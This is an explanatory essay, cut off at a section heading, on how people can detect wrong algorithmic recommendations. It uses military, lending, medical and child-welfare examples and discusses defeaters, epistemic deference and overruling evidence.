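# Spotting When an Algorithm Is Wrong: Independent Reasons for Doubt and the Role of Explanations

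## Why a wrong recommendation is hard to notice

Banks, hospitals, employers and armed forces use algorithms to help people decide about individual cases. The algorithm takes in data about a case and produces a recommendation, such as a score, a label, a diagnosis or an answer in words, which a person then follows or rejects. All such algorithms make mistakes, and the person may know roughly how often without being able to tell whether a particular recommendation is wrong. Following a recommendation that should have been rejected is *over-reliance*, and rejecting a sound one is *under-reliance*. Someone who becomes more suspicious of every recommendation reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. To do better, a person needs reasons for doubt that arise mainly when the recommendation is wrong. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists have all studied where such reasons could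 come from.

*Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) compares two military episodes from the 1980s, presenting the first as a success and the second as a disaster.

### The missile alarm of 1983

In September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites had been in formal service for less than a year. A computer algorithm processed their signals to detect missile launches from US territory, and operators could also view the sensor images. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer on the night of 26 September when the algorithm registered a launch. In a 2013 BBC interview, *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The algorithm then registered four more launches, and the wording on the screen changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

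*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives the most careful reconstruction of what happened next. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. They also saw no confirmation of a launch in the picture. Petrov told the BBC that radar operators had registered no missiles either, but this was weak evidence at the time because ground radar would not have detected a real attack in its first few minutes.

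Petrov's other reasons for doubt came from background knowledge. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in a tense year, and he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. He also knew the system was new and that false alarms happened. Even the strength of the alert bothered him, because a detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he was not sure it could have passed them all under the circumstances. He called army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

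He was right, although he later put the odds at fifty-fifty. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden attributes the alarm to a rare alignment of the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields, which maximized the sunlight that high clouds reflected towards the sensor. This fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

The popular story that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably too strong. Podvig points out that the alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, that the higher command centers would likely have recognized it as false, and that Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations before ordering a launch. This doesn't make Petrov's reasoning any worse. The system reported high confidence and an equipment check found no fault, yet he still found reasons for doubt that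 were independent of the algorithm.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. During the fight, an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner and killed about 290 people.

The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the data that Aegis recorded were accurate and showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to judge that themselves. One operator queried the aircraft's transponder and received a code that American intelligence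 associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code plausibly came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had set his equipment to query the area of the airfield and the setting did not automatically follow the moving target. He never received the code again, but by then the crew had entered the track into the system as an F-14.

There was a good deal of evidence against the label. A message to the ships five days earlier had listed Flight 655 as a Sunday departure, and this was a Sunday, though the flight left 27 minutes late. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The plainest evidence was the altitude. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when his own display would have shown it climbing. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed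 the report on without checking it. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The investigators found that the altitude reading was on the console directly in front of him. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp instead put it on screens far from where the crew followed the flight path, which would make this a problem of room layout.

The investigators called in a medical team, which suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that a person already convinced of a story may misperceive data that conflict with it. It is less clear how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive, since the captain had less than five minutes and had to treat an unidentified aircraft closing on his ship as a possible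 attacker.

Strictly speaking, no algorithm erred on the Vincennes. People based the false label on one stray signal, and the computer's own measurements were the best evidence against it. So a reason for doubt can come from the same computer, as long as it comes from something other than the claim in question.

### Epistemic dependence

In 1998 the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven described users who have no such reason. A user who depends on a system in this way can explain what she did only in terms of the system, and she may be unable to offer "system independent reasons". Petrov could offer several, and the air-threat adviser could have found one by looking down.

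Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a user *epistemically dependent* on a system if it is difficult for the user to verify the system's outputs independently. The definition does not require trust, so someone whose employer makes her follow a system she considers poor is just as dependent on it as an admirer would be. The harder the outputs are to verify, the more dependent the user is. Their everyday example is HireVue, whose software scores recorded job interviews. Recruiters can watch the recordings and judge for themselves, but they rarely have the time, so they depend on the score. The Dutch tax authority made serious mistakes with an algorithm that scored benefit applications for risk of fraud.

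Some philosophers hold that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it to be true. Nobody can know a falsehood, so a recruiter breaks this rule whenever she acts on a wrong score, and she has no means of noticing. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think she deserves little blame, because she could not realistically have checked the score. They blame the crew of the Vincennes more, because the crew had the contrary information available.

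Some outputs can't be verified even with time. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that someone can verify from outputs that nobody can. A biopsy shows whether a mole is cancerous, but no similar test shows whether a job applicant is a "good candidate". Reasonable committees disagree about what counts as good, and even if the person hired does well, a better applicant may have been in the pool. The distinction is perhaps too sharp, since a hiring score usually rests on some claims that a recruiter could check, such as whether the applicant can write software. But checking those claims would not establish that the overall verdict was right.

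Even a good track record does not show which recommendations are wrong. Suppose an algorithm answers yes-or-no questions and gets 90 percent of them right. Of 1,000 recommendations, about 100 are wrong. A user who overrides 100 at random will on average correct 10 mistakes and spoil 90 right answers, which lowers accuracy from 90 percent to 82. If following a wrong recommendation is as harmful as overriding a right one, an override helps only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. The user therefore needs evidence about the particular case that raises the chance of error from 10 percent to above 50, and a vague unease is unlikely to be enough.

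Often the user does not even know the algorithm's average accuracy. Hiring managers, for example, never see how the candidates the software rejected would have done in the job, so they don't find out when it rejects a good one.

A user can understand exactly how an algorithm works and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of an algorithm that decides between A and not-A by flipping a coin. Its user can understand it completely, but if she has to choose between A and not-A with no other information, she still depends on it. Because she understands the algorithm, she knows to give its output no weight, but she needs evidence about A to know which answer is true.

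### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

So far "wrong" has meant false, as with the missiles that nobody had launched. A prediction about a person can be wrong in two different ways, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) gives a notation that distinguishes them. Suppose a bank wants to lend only to people who will repay.

| Symbol | Name | For a loan applicant |
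|---|---|---|
| *y* | true label | 1 if she would repay, 0 if she would default |
| *p*(*x*) | true probability | the chance that a person with her data *x* would repay |
| *p̂*(*x*) | estimated probability | the model's estimate of that chance |
| *τ* | threshold | the bank approves only above this value |

The bank approves the loan if *p̂*(*x*) > *τ*. Its decision is *normatively* correct if it matches *y*, that is, if the bank approves an applicant who would repay or rejects one who would not. ("Normative" refers here to the bank's own aims, whether or not they are good.) The decision is *epistemically* correct if the bank would have made the same decision using the true probability *p*(*x*) in place of *p̂*(*x*).

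A bank might lend only to applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is at least 0.8. One applicant's data give her a true probability of 0.7, and the model estimates it perfectly. The bank turns her down, although she would have repaid, as would 70 in 100 people with her data. The decision is wrong about her, but it follows correctly from her data, and a better model using the same data would not have helped. A second applicant has a true probability of 0.9, but the model estimates it at 0.75, so the bank turns her down too. If she is one of the 10 in 100 people with her data who would default, the rejection turns out to be correct, even though the model misjudged her data.

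The bank cannot see either failure, because it has only *p̂* and *τ*. It never learns *y* for the people it rejects, and it never observes *p*(*x*) for anyone.

The data can also be false. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore distinguish an applicant's true features from the features on file, which the actual decision uses. General Crist officially defended the Vincennes's captain on similar grounds, holding that the decision to fire was correct given the information the captain had, which was a report of a descending F-14. The true probability is also relative to a set of features, so if the bank starts to record one more, *p*(*x*) may cross the threshold although nothing about the applicant has changed.

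### How far a reason stands from the model

Reasons for doubt differ in how much they depend on the model. Outside evidence about the case, such as a payslip that the bank never saw or Petrov's belief about how wars begin, does not depend on it at all. This evidence can show that the recommendation is false (a *rebutting* reason), whereas the other sources of doubt mostly show that the model is a poor guide in this case (an *undercutting* reason).

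People can test a model externally by running it on cases with known answers, comparing the current case with its training data, or checking whether an equally good model gives the same answer. These tests examine the model's behavior but measure it against a standard independent of the model.

The model's stated confidence is a weak check on its verdict because the same data and computation produce both, so whatever corrupts one is likely to corrupt the other. The loan model's *p̂*(*x*) is an example, and so, roughly, was the word "highest" on Petrov's screen.

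Finally, a model may offer a *rationale*, an argument in words for its output that may not reflect how it reached that output. A reader can at least compare a model's stated confidence with results over many cases. A rationale is one-sided, and it helps mainly when it contains claims the reader can check, because checking them provides outside evidence.

A reason to doubt an algorithm can be independent of it and still be weak. In 1983, the radar operators had reported no missiles. Their information was entirely independent of the satellite algorithm, but in the first minutes it was almost worthless as evidence against the algorithm's warning.

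Two common kinds of explanation are hard to place in this order. A *feature attribution* scores how much each input pushed the output up or down, such as how much a short credit history lowered an applicant's estimate. LIME and SHAP are the best-known tools for this. A *counterfactual explanation* gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a somewhat higher income at which the bank would have approved the loan. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp count explanations from separate tools as independent of the algorithm, because the tools are not part of it, but say these explanations cannot supply the kind of evidence that a flight schedule can. Robbins is more skeptical. He compares an attribution to a translation from a language that nobody present speaks. He argues that the model's patterns are too complex for people to put into words, so a user cannot judge how faithfully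 the tool has represented them. On his view, a recruiter who uses such a tool to check a doubtful score gets a second output that she cannot verify.

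## Reasons against the answer and reasons against its source

Philosophers call a reason that weakens the case for a belief a *defeater*. John Pollock and Joseph Cruz distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply this distinction to algorithms. A rebutting defeater counts against the claim itself, while an undercutting defeater counts only against the support for it and leaves open whether the claim is true.

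In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann illustrates undercutting with Fred, who sees widgets that look red and believes they are red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him a red light is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance no longer gives Fred a reason to think so. A delivery note listing the widgets as white would have been a rebutting reason. On the Vincennes, the flight schedule was a rebutting reason against the label "F-14". A warning that the operator's equipment was still querying the airfield would have been an undercutting reason.

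### A flag for fraud

Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. Its classifier flags 90 percent of the fraudulent applications (its *sensitivity*) and passes 90 percent of the honest ones (its *specificity*). It therefore flags 900 fraudulent applications and 900 honest ones, so half of its flags are wrong even though it classifies 90 percent of all applications correctly.

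Odds make it easier to add further evidence. Before the flag, the odds of fraud are 1 to 9. A fraudulent application is nine times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (90 percent versus 10 percent), so the flag has a *likelihood ratio* of 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, or even odds.

Now a case worker finds a rebutting reason, a payroll record that matches the income the applicant declared. Suppose such records turn up in 80 percent of honest applications and 10 percent of fraudulent ones. The record has a likelihood ratio of 1/8, so the odds of fraud fall to 1 to 8, a probability of about 11 percent.

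Suppose that instead of the record she learns that the applicant recently moved house, and that the classifier performs badly on recent movers. It flags 60 percent of the frauds among them and 50 percent of the honest applicants. Fraud is as common among movers as among everyone else, so the move itself is not evidence either way. But what she has learned is an undercutting reason, because it lowers the flag's likelihood ratio to only 1.2 and the probability of fraud to about 12 percent.

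| What the case worker knows | Odds of fraud | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the applicant | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Flag | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Flag and payroll record | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| Flag and recent move | 2 to 15 | 12% |
| Flag, record and move | 1 to 60 | 1.6% |

The record and the move have almost the same effect here, but their limits differ. Strong enough evidence of honesty could push the probability of fraud close to zero, whereas the move can only cancel the increase caused by the flag. Even if the classifier flagged movers at random, the probability would fall only to the base rate of 10 percent.

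So an undercutting reason can justify an override only if the base rate is already against the recommendation. For example, an applicant whom the classifier passes as honest normally has a 1.2 percent chance of being a fraud, but a mover who passes has about an 8 percent chance, because the classifier passes movers almost regardless of whether they are honest. A pass is therefore almost no evidence of a mover's honesty, but the case worker still has no reason to treat the mover as a fraud, because most applicants are honest.

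### Definitions in terms of probability

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp make the distinction precise with two definitions from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen. Let H be a claim (the applicant is a fraud), E the evidence for it (the flag), D the possible defeater and K the background knowledge. D is a rebutting defeater, which Kotzen calls "opposing", if it meets two conditions:

*p*(H | E & D) < *p*(H | E) and *p*(H | D) < *p*(H)

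The payroll record meets both conditions. It lowers the probability of fraud from 50 to 11 percent when the case worker knows about the flag, and from 10 to 1.4 percent when she does not. The move fails the second, because on its own it leaves the probability at 10 percent.

For undercutting, Kotzen compares how strongly E supports H before and after D joins the background knowledge. His preferred measure of support, *d*, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

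*d*(E, H, K) = log [ *p*(E | H & K) / *p*(E | ¬H & K) ]

D undercuts if *d*(E, H, K) > *d*(E, H, K & D). With logarithms to base 2, each unit of support doubles the odds. The flag gives 3.2 units of support for fraud, but only 0.3 after the case worker learns of the move. The record does not change the flag's 3.2 units, but it adds 3 units of support against fraud.

Neither definition requires the defeater to be strong. A record found in 80 percent of honest applications and 70 percent of fraudulent ones would count as rebutting, although it lowers the probability of fraud only from 50 to 47 percent. Someone deciding whether to override the algorithm needs to know the likelihood ratio as well as the type of defeater.

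Some reasons count against both the answer and its source, and Kotzen allows for such hybrids. The move would be a hybrid if movers were also more honest than average. Other reasons are hard to classify. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that a counterfactual can be a rebutting reason when it shows that a hiring model would have accepted a rejected woman if she had been a man. This looks more like an undercutting reason, since learning that the model responds to gender casts doubt on the rejection without showing that this candidate is good at the job.

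The definition of rebutting needs a prior probability for the claim, and frequentist statisticians are reluctant to give one. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore offer an alternative based on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's *severity requirement*. According to Mayo, data support a claim only if they agree with it and the claim would probably have done worse on the test had it been false. The flag agrees with the claim of fraud, and an honest applicant would have avoided it 90 percent of the time. An honest mover would have avoided it only half the time, so the test is not severe for movers. On this approach, an undercutting reason shows that the test is not severe, and a rebutting reason is data that disagree with the claim.

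A rebutting reason can also be a severe test. If the applicant were a fraud, the payroll record would have been missing 90 percent of the time, so the claim that she is honest has passed as severe a test as the claim of fraud has. The probability of fraud falls to 11 percent almost entirely because of the base rate. Severity is useful when nobody knows the base rate, but a case worker who knows the base rate should use it.

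### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of the flag and the record is correct only if the two are *conditionally independent*. That is, among fraudulent applicants, the classifier flags those with the record as often as those without it, and likewise among honest applicants. This is plausible if the classifier had no access to payroll records or anything closely related to them.

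Suppose, however, that payroll records were among its inputs. It will then flag someone who has the record only if the rest of the application looks very suspicious. The numbers might come out like this:

| | Fraudulent | Flagged frauds | Honest | Flagged honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With payroll record | 100 | 72 | 7,200 | 72 |
| Without payroll record | 900 | 828 | 1,800 | 828 |
| All applications | 1,000 | 900 | 9,000 | 900 |

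The classifier's overall sensitivity and specificity are still 90 percent, and the record still appears in 10 percent of fraudulent applications and 80 percent of honest ones. But of the 144 flagged applicants who have the record, 72 are frauds. A case worker who multiplies by 1/8 again will put the chance of fraud at 11 percent instead of 50 percent, because she has counted the record twice, once through the flag and once directly.

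The record is still good evidence of honesty in general, since only 100 of the 7,300 applicants who have it are frauds. But it adds no further evidence once the case worker knows about the flag, so it fails Kotzen's first condition and is not a defeater.

Few real classifiers weigh their inputs this well. If this one had the record but gave it too little weight, the true probability would lie between 11 and 50 percent. The agency therefore can't dismiss a piece of information just because the model already had it. It would have to look up how often flags on people with such records were correct.

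### Deferring to a better source

So far the case worker has combined the classifier's output with her own reasons. Some philosophers think that a person facing a more reliable source should not do this. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger criticizes the best-known version of this view, Linda Zagzebski's "Preemption Thesis", which holds that someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt the belief and let it replace all her own reasons on the question.

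The main argument for preemption is that if a source is reliably more accurate than its user, mixing in the user's own judgment risks lowering her accuracy. Lange (2025) applies this argument to algorithms in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. A user who overrides a 90 percent accurate algorithm at random loses accuracy. But the argument doesn't cover a user whose reasons for doubt arise mainly when the algorithm is wrong.

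In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a more limited version, based on undercutting. An authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that someone has already evaluated her evidence better than she could, which undercuts her direct use of it. The classifier that weighed payroll records correctly is a clear example. Once the case worker knows about its flag, she should ignore the record, because the flag already takes it into account and she would otherwise count it twice.

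The argument depends on the authority having the layperson's evidence. Grundmann says that an expert has typically considered all of it. That assumption may be fair for a doctor who has listened to a patient, but it is much less safe for a model with a fixed list of inputs. Grundmann also limits preemption to reasons within the expert's domain, and he defines expertise by method. An astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than a layperson, but she is no better at seeing that it has appeared in the night sky. Similarly, a fraud classifier may be better than a case worker at combining the fields of an application but have no advantage in assessing a letter it never received.

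The rival *total-evidence* view treats the authority's verdict as one strong reason among others. Lange defends it for AI, partly because users who see a system's good record may wrongly assume that it has already considered what they know. He lists four grounds for withholding or revisiting deference:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
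- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A user with none of these grounds adopts the output, so this view is closer to preemption than its name suggests. The first two grounds are undercutting reasons, and the others are usually rebutting ones. Lange does not say how strong a ground must be, and every system makes some recurring errors, so we still need the fraud calculation to decide whether a particular ground is enough.

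The views differ most clearly when the user and the model reach different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, a radiologist reads a scan as clear, but the model reports a tumor. Preemption gives her reading no weight. Whether it deserves any depends on how far her mistakes overlap with the model's. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra compares a model that is right whenever the doctor is right with a more accurate model that is sometimes wrong when the doctor is right. He concludes that the doctor should defer completely to the less accurate model and only partly to the more accurate one.

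For example, suppose that half of the scans contain a tumor, that the model is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent, and that each is as accurate on scans with a tumor as on scans without one.

| Chance that the model is wrong | Mistakes are independent | The doctor shares all the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| When they disagree | 31% | 0% |
| When they agree | 3% | 11% |

In both columns, the doctor should side with the model if she has to answer yes or no, so preemption leads her to the right answer, though it can still give her the wrong level of confidence in it. If the model outputs "no tumor" and the doctor disagrees, a 31 percent chance that she is right could well justify a biopsy.

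Mishra also considers a simple way to combine the two opinions, in which the doctor updates her own probability by Bayes' theorem, using the model's measured sensitivity and specificity. He objects that this ignores how good the doctor is. Three doctors with sensitivities and specificities of 70, 80 and 90 percent would end with the same probability if they began with the same one. This may be less of a problem than it sounds, because a doctor whose probabilities are well calibrated has already allowed for her own reliability. Double counting is a more serious problem. If she and the model looked at the same scan, their opinions are probably not independent, and the model's average error rates are the wrong numbers to use. Mishra suggests comparing opinions on the shared information first, then adding whatever only the doctor knows, such as a family history of cancer.

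Preemptionists are right that a user should not count again evidence that a better judge has already weighed properly. But she should keep evidence the model lacked, as defenders of total evidence rightly say, and even a less accurate second reading carries information if its errors differ from the model's. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz go further in their workshop abstract *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, saying that preemption is false under reasonable assumptions about reliability.

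### Outrageous outputs

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption seems to leave people with no grounds for rejecting even absurd answers. Someone who has set aside all her own reasons has none left for doubting a calculator that displays "2+2=5" or a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life.

The total-evidence view easily accounts for such cases. Suppose a claim has a one-in-a-million chance of being true before anyone consults the source, and the source is right 999 times in 1,000 whether the claim is true or false. After the source endorses the claim, its probability is still only about one in a thousand, so a malfunction is a much better explanation of the endorsement.

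Grundmann replies that preemption doesn't exclude a layperson's reasons from outside the expert's domain, and that these are enough to reject some outrageous judgments. He accepts that she will have to go along with other outrageous judgments, but he doesn't think this is much of a problem, because such judgments are sometimes true. If a rope tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 meters, the gap between it and the ground would be 1.9 meters all the way round. People tend to guess that the rope would still lie almost flat on the ground, and someone who rejected the correct answer because it seemed absurd would be making a mistake.

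The total-evidence view can accommodate the rope case if users weigh each impression by how accurate similar impressions are. An adult's sense that 2+2 is not 5 is almost infallible, but her sense of planetary geometry is poor. Preemptionists can arguably accommodate the calculator case too, because Grundmann counts a source as an expert relative to someone only if it is more reliable than she is, and no calculator is noticeably more reliable than an adult at adding two and two.

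### Reliability without understanding

Both views assume that the user can tell which sources are reliable. She can't judge an opaque model's reliability by following its reasoning, but Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that she doesn't need to. On their view, *computational reliabilism*, medical staff may justifiably believe an opaque program's calculation of a chemotherapy dose if the program is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability comes from comparing its results with known solutions and experimental data, from checking that they are not artifacts of the model, from its history of success and failure, and from expert judgment.

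In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) likewise argue that people can trust a model they cannot explain if it is reliable and its use is ethically justifiable. They point out that doctors have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works.

However, high accuracy is not enough for reliability. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to identify criminals from ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5. Durán argues that this score does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network ignores. Anyone who knows this from general knowledge of the subject has an undercutting reason against every output of the network.

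A reliable algorithm can also become unreliable. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a model that learns to diagnose more severe cancers in people who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model may then overdiagnose people in that area. Doctors may not notice, because a patient who has had an unnecessary operation looks much like one whom the operation saved. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized trials would reveal the problem.

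Computational reliabilism gives a good account of why someone may start by believing a recommendation but a less complete one of when to stop, though Durán accepts that reliable algorithms sometimes err. The fraud classifier is fairly reliable for applicants in general but almost useless for people who have moved house. A flagged mover belongs to both groups, so how reliable the classifier is in their case depends on which group we use. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. An undercutting reason often works by placing the case in a narrower group for which the model's record is worse.

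### When a doctor and a model disagree

Medical ethicists have turned these positions into rules for doctors. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) identify three in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. Some writers say the doctor should defer to the model because it has the better record or has learned from many experts. Legal and ethical guidelines such as the EU's AI Act require that people be able to overrule a model, but rarely specify when they should. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose calling in a second doctor whenever the first disagrees with the model, because two doctors can exchange reasons.

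Pozzi and colleagues test the rules on an imaginary case. A 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of intestinal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-validated model recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. She can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with these drugs. The model has compared the case with many similar ones, which she could not do.

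The doctor and the algorithm each have information the other lacks, so if the doctor either defers to the algorithm or overrules it, some of what is known about the patient goes unused. Consulting a second doctor would take time and might lead to yet another proposed treatment. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor could treat the disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, gather more evidence or settle on a shorter course of the drug. This fits the total-evidence view well. But a compromise between two treatments is not necessarily safer than either, and the doctor would need evidence for the shorter course too.

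The two recommendations may differ because the model's guards against another clot and the doctor's against bleeding, even if the facts aren't in dispute. Durán and Jongsma describe a similar choice in treating premature babies. When an algorithm reliably detects a raised risk of infection, some doctors give antibiotics immediately, while others wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction. Rebutting and undercutting reasons bear on whether the prediction is true, but they can't settle how much risk of harm from a drug is acceptable.

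Pozzi and colleagues also warn against being reassured when a doctor and a model agree, since both can be wrong. Kempt and Nagel's rule does not catch these shared errors. If a doctor shares all of the model's mistakes, as in the right-hand column of the table above, the rule brings in a second doctor only when the model is right.

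## Evidence the model lacked or had wrong

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good reason to override a prediction. A statistical formula gives a man a 90 percent chance of going to the movies. A clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't include. She should predict that he will stay at home, however good the formula's record is.

The broken leg is an unusually strong rebutting reason because the clinician can easily confirm it and hardly anyone goes to the movies on a freshly broken leg. Most facts that make people want to override a prediction are weaker.

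By 1954, about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with informal clinical judgment, and the statistical predictions did at least as well in every one. In a 1989 article, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust accepted that a clinician can beat a formula by spotting a rare fact, but they warned that clinicians who are free to override the formula "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted on the website CogSci Summaries).

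A few false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose the formula predicts 1,000 trips to the movies and 900 of them take place. Ten of the people who stay at home have broken legs. A clinician who overrides the formula only in those ten cases raises its accuracy from 90 to 91 percent. But about a dozen more overrides, made for reasons no better than chance, would erase that gain.

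### Overruling evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues formalize the broken-leg case. As before, *p*(*x*) is the true probability that a loan applicant with data *x* would repay, and *τ* is the bank's threshold. Let *e* be a further fact about her, and *p*(*x*, *e*) the probability that she would repay given both *x* and *e*. The fact is *overruling evidence* if it changes the correct decision, that is, if exactly one of *p*(*x*) and *p*(*x*, *e*) is above *τ*.

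Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the applicant's data give her a probability of 0.7. A signed contract for a better job that raises it to 0.85 is overruling evidence, while a reference that raises it to 0.75 is relevant but does not change the decision. In both cases the bank had correctly judged the data it had. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student whose professor accuses her of cheating, and who then produces earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history.

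A theorem also supports taking such evidence into account. If the decision maker uses the true probabilities, decisions that use both *x* and *e* will on average be wrong no more often than decisions that use *x* alone. This is because someone who has both can always ignore *e*, so the best way of using both cannot be worse than the best way of using *x*.

However, this is guaranteed to hold for the number of mistakes only when the threshold is 0.5. A bank that lends only when the probability of repayment is above 0.8 is in effect treating a default as four times as costly as turning away a good customer, so it isn't trying to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose 200 applicants have the same data and a true repayment probability of 0.85, and the bank approves them all. It then learns a fact that splits them into two groups of 100, the first with a repayment rate of 95 percent and the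 second with 75 percent. The bank now rejects everyone in the second group.

| | Without the further fact | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants who default | 30 | 5 |
| Rejected applicants who would have repaid | 0 | 75 |
| Wrong decisions | 30 | 80 |
| Cost, counting a default as 4 and a lost customer as 1 | 120 | 95 |

The extra evidence has more than doubled the number of wrong decisions but made them less serious. The expected loss cannot rise at any threshold.

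A bigger limitation is that the theorem compares ideal decision makers, while Meehl's warning was about real ones. A bank has no model that gives *p*(*x*, *e*) for any letter an applicant might bring. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual roles, since the applicant now has to explain why her evidence should change the bank's estimate, and the two sides negotiate. They think a bank has most reason to listen when its model predicts poorly or is uncertain about the case. Sometimes no overruling evidence exists. If everything about an applicant suggests that she will default, but she will win the lottery and repay, nobody can show the bank its mistake in advance.

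### False inputs and what-if access

A model can also use the right kind of information but have the wrong details. An applicant may have changed jobs since she filled in the form, her credit history may list the same loan twice, or the bank may have found court records for someone else with her name. She often can't notice such errors, because she knows only the details she supplied herself.

A false input is at first an undercutting reason. If the bank's file lists two loans for an applicant who has one, the model's estimate is for a person with two loans and may or may not also fit her. To find out whether the error mattered, someone has to run the model again with the correct value. The applicant can do this if she has what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if* access, which lets her obtain the model's estimates for a limited set of inputs that she chooses.

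Suppose the model's estimate was 0.74 with two loans on file, against a threshold of 0.8. If the estimate with one loan is 0.83, correcting the file reverses the decision. If it is 0.77, the file was wrong but the bank would have rejected the applicant anyway. She can't learn from the model which of its inputs are false, so she still needs evidence from elsewhere, such as a statement from the lender.

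Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically incorrect if the applicant can show her true data and the model decides differently when given those data. The proof assumes that the model makes epistemically correct decisions. They argue that a bank could hardly deny this assumption without doubting the model it relies on. That is a good answer to the bank, but it doesn't settle whether the applicant will repay, since the model may misjudge her true data too.

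### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

One of the best field studies of overrides was possible because a risk score used false inputs. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the score in August 2016 for calls to its child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls the county should investigate. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely someone is to report the child again, and it shows the highest risk on a scale from 1 to 20. If the placement score for any child is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

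The county later found that its database had been returning zeros for some inputs. Most of the displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done with 11,802 referrals.

The staff took the tool into account. Among calls with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, they investigated 58 percent before the launch and 71 percent after it. But they also overrode the tool, and did so more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 percent of the calls that it labeled mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that it labeled mandatory by mistake.

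They were better at noticing risks the score had missed. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. Their suspicions were mostly right. Social workers who visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range. Scores that were too high made less difference, except at the top of the scale.

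De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Staff heard the call itself, which the tool had no access to. They could still look up the correct values in the county's records, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It's an open question whether people who start the job with the score in front of them would do as well.

The staff may not have realized that any score was wrong. Someone who hears an alarming call and finds a long history in the records may investigate regardless of the score. The tool displayed none of its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff might have discovered the fault if it had, but they also see a risk that staff would have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped consulting the original records.

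The results also provide little evidence about overrides of correctly calculated scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly compared decisions with the score the tool should have shown, so a screener who had an excellent reason to disagree with such a score would appear to be mistaken.

### Testing for knowledge that a model lacks

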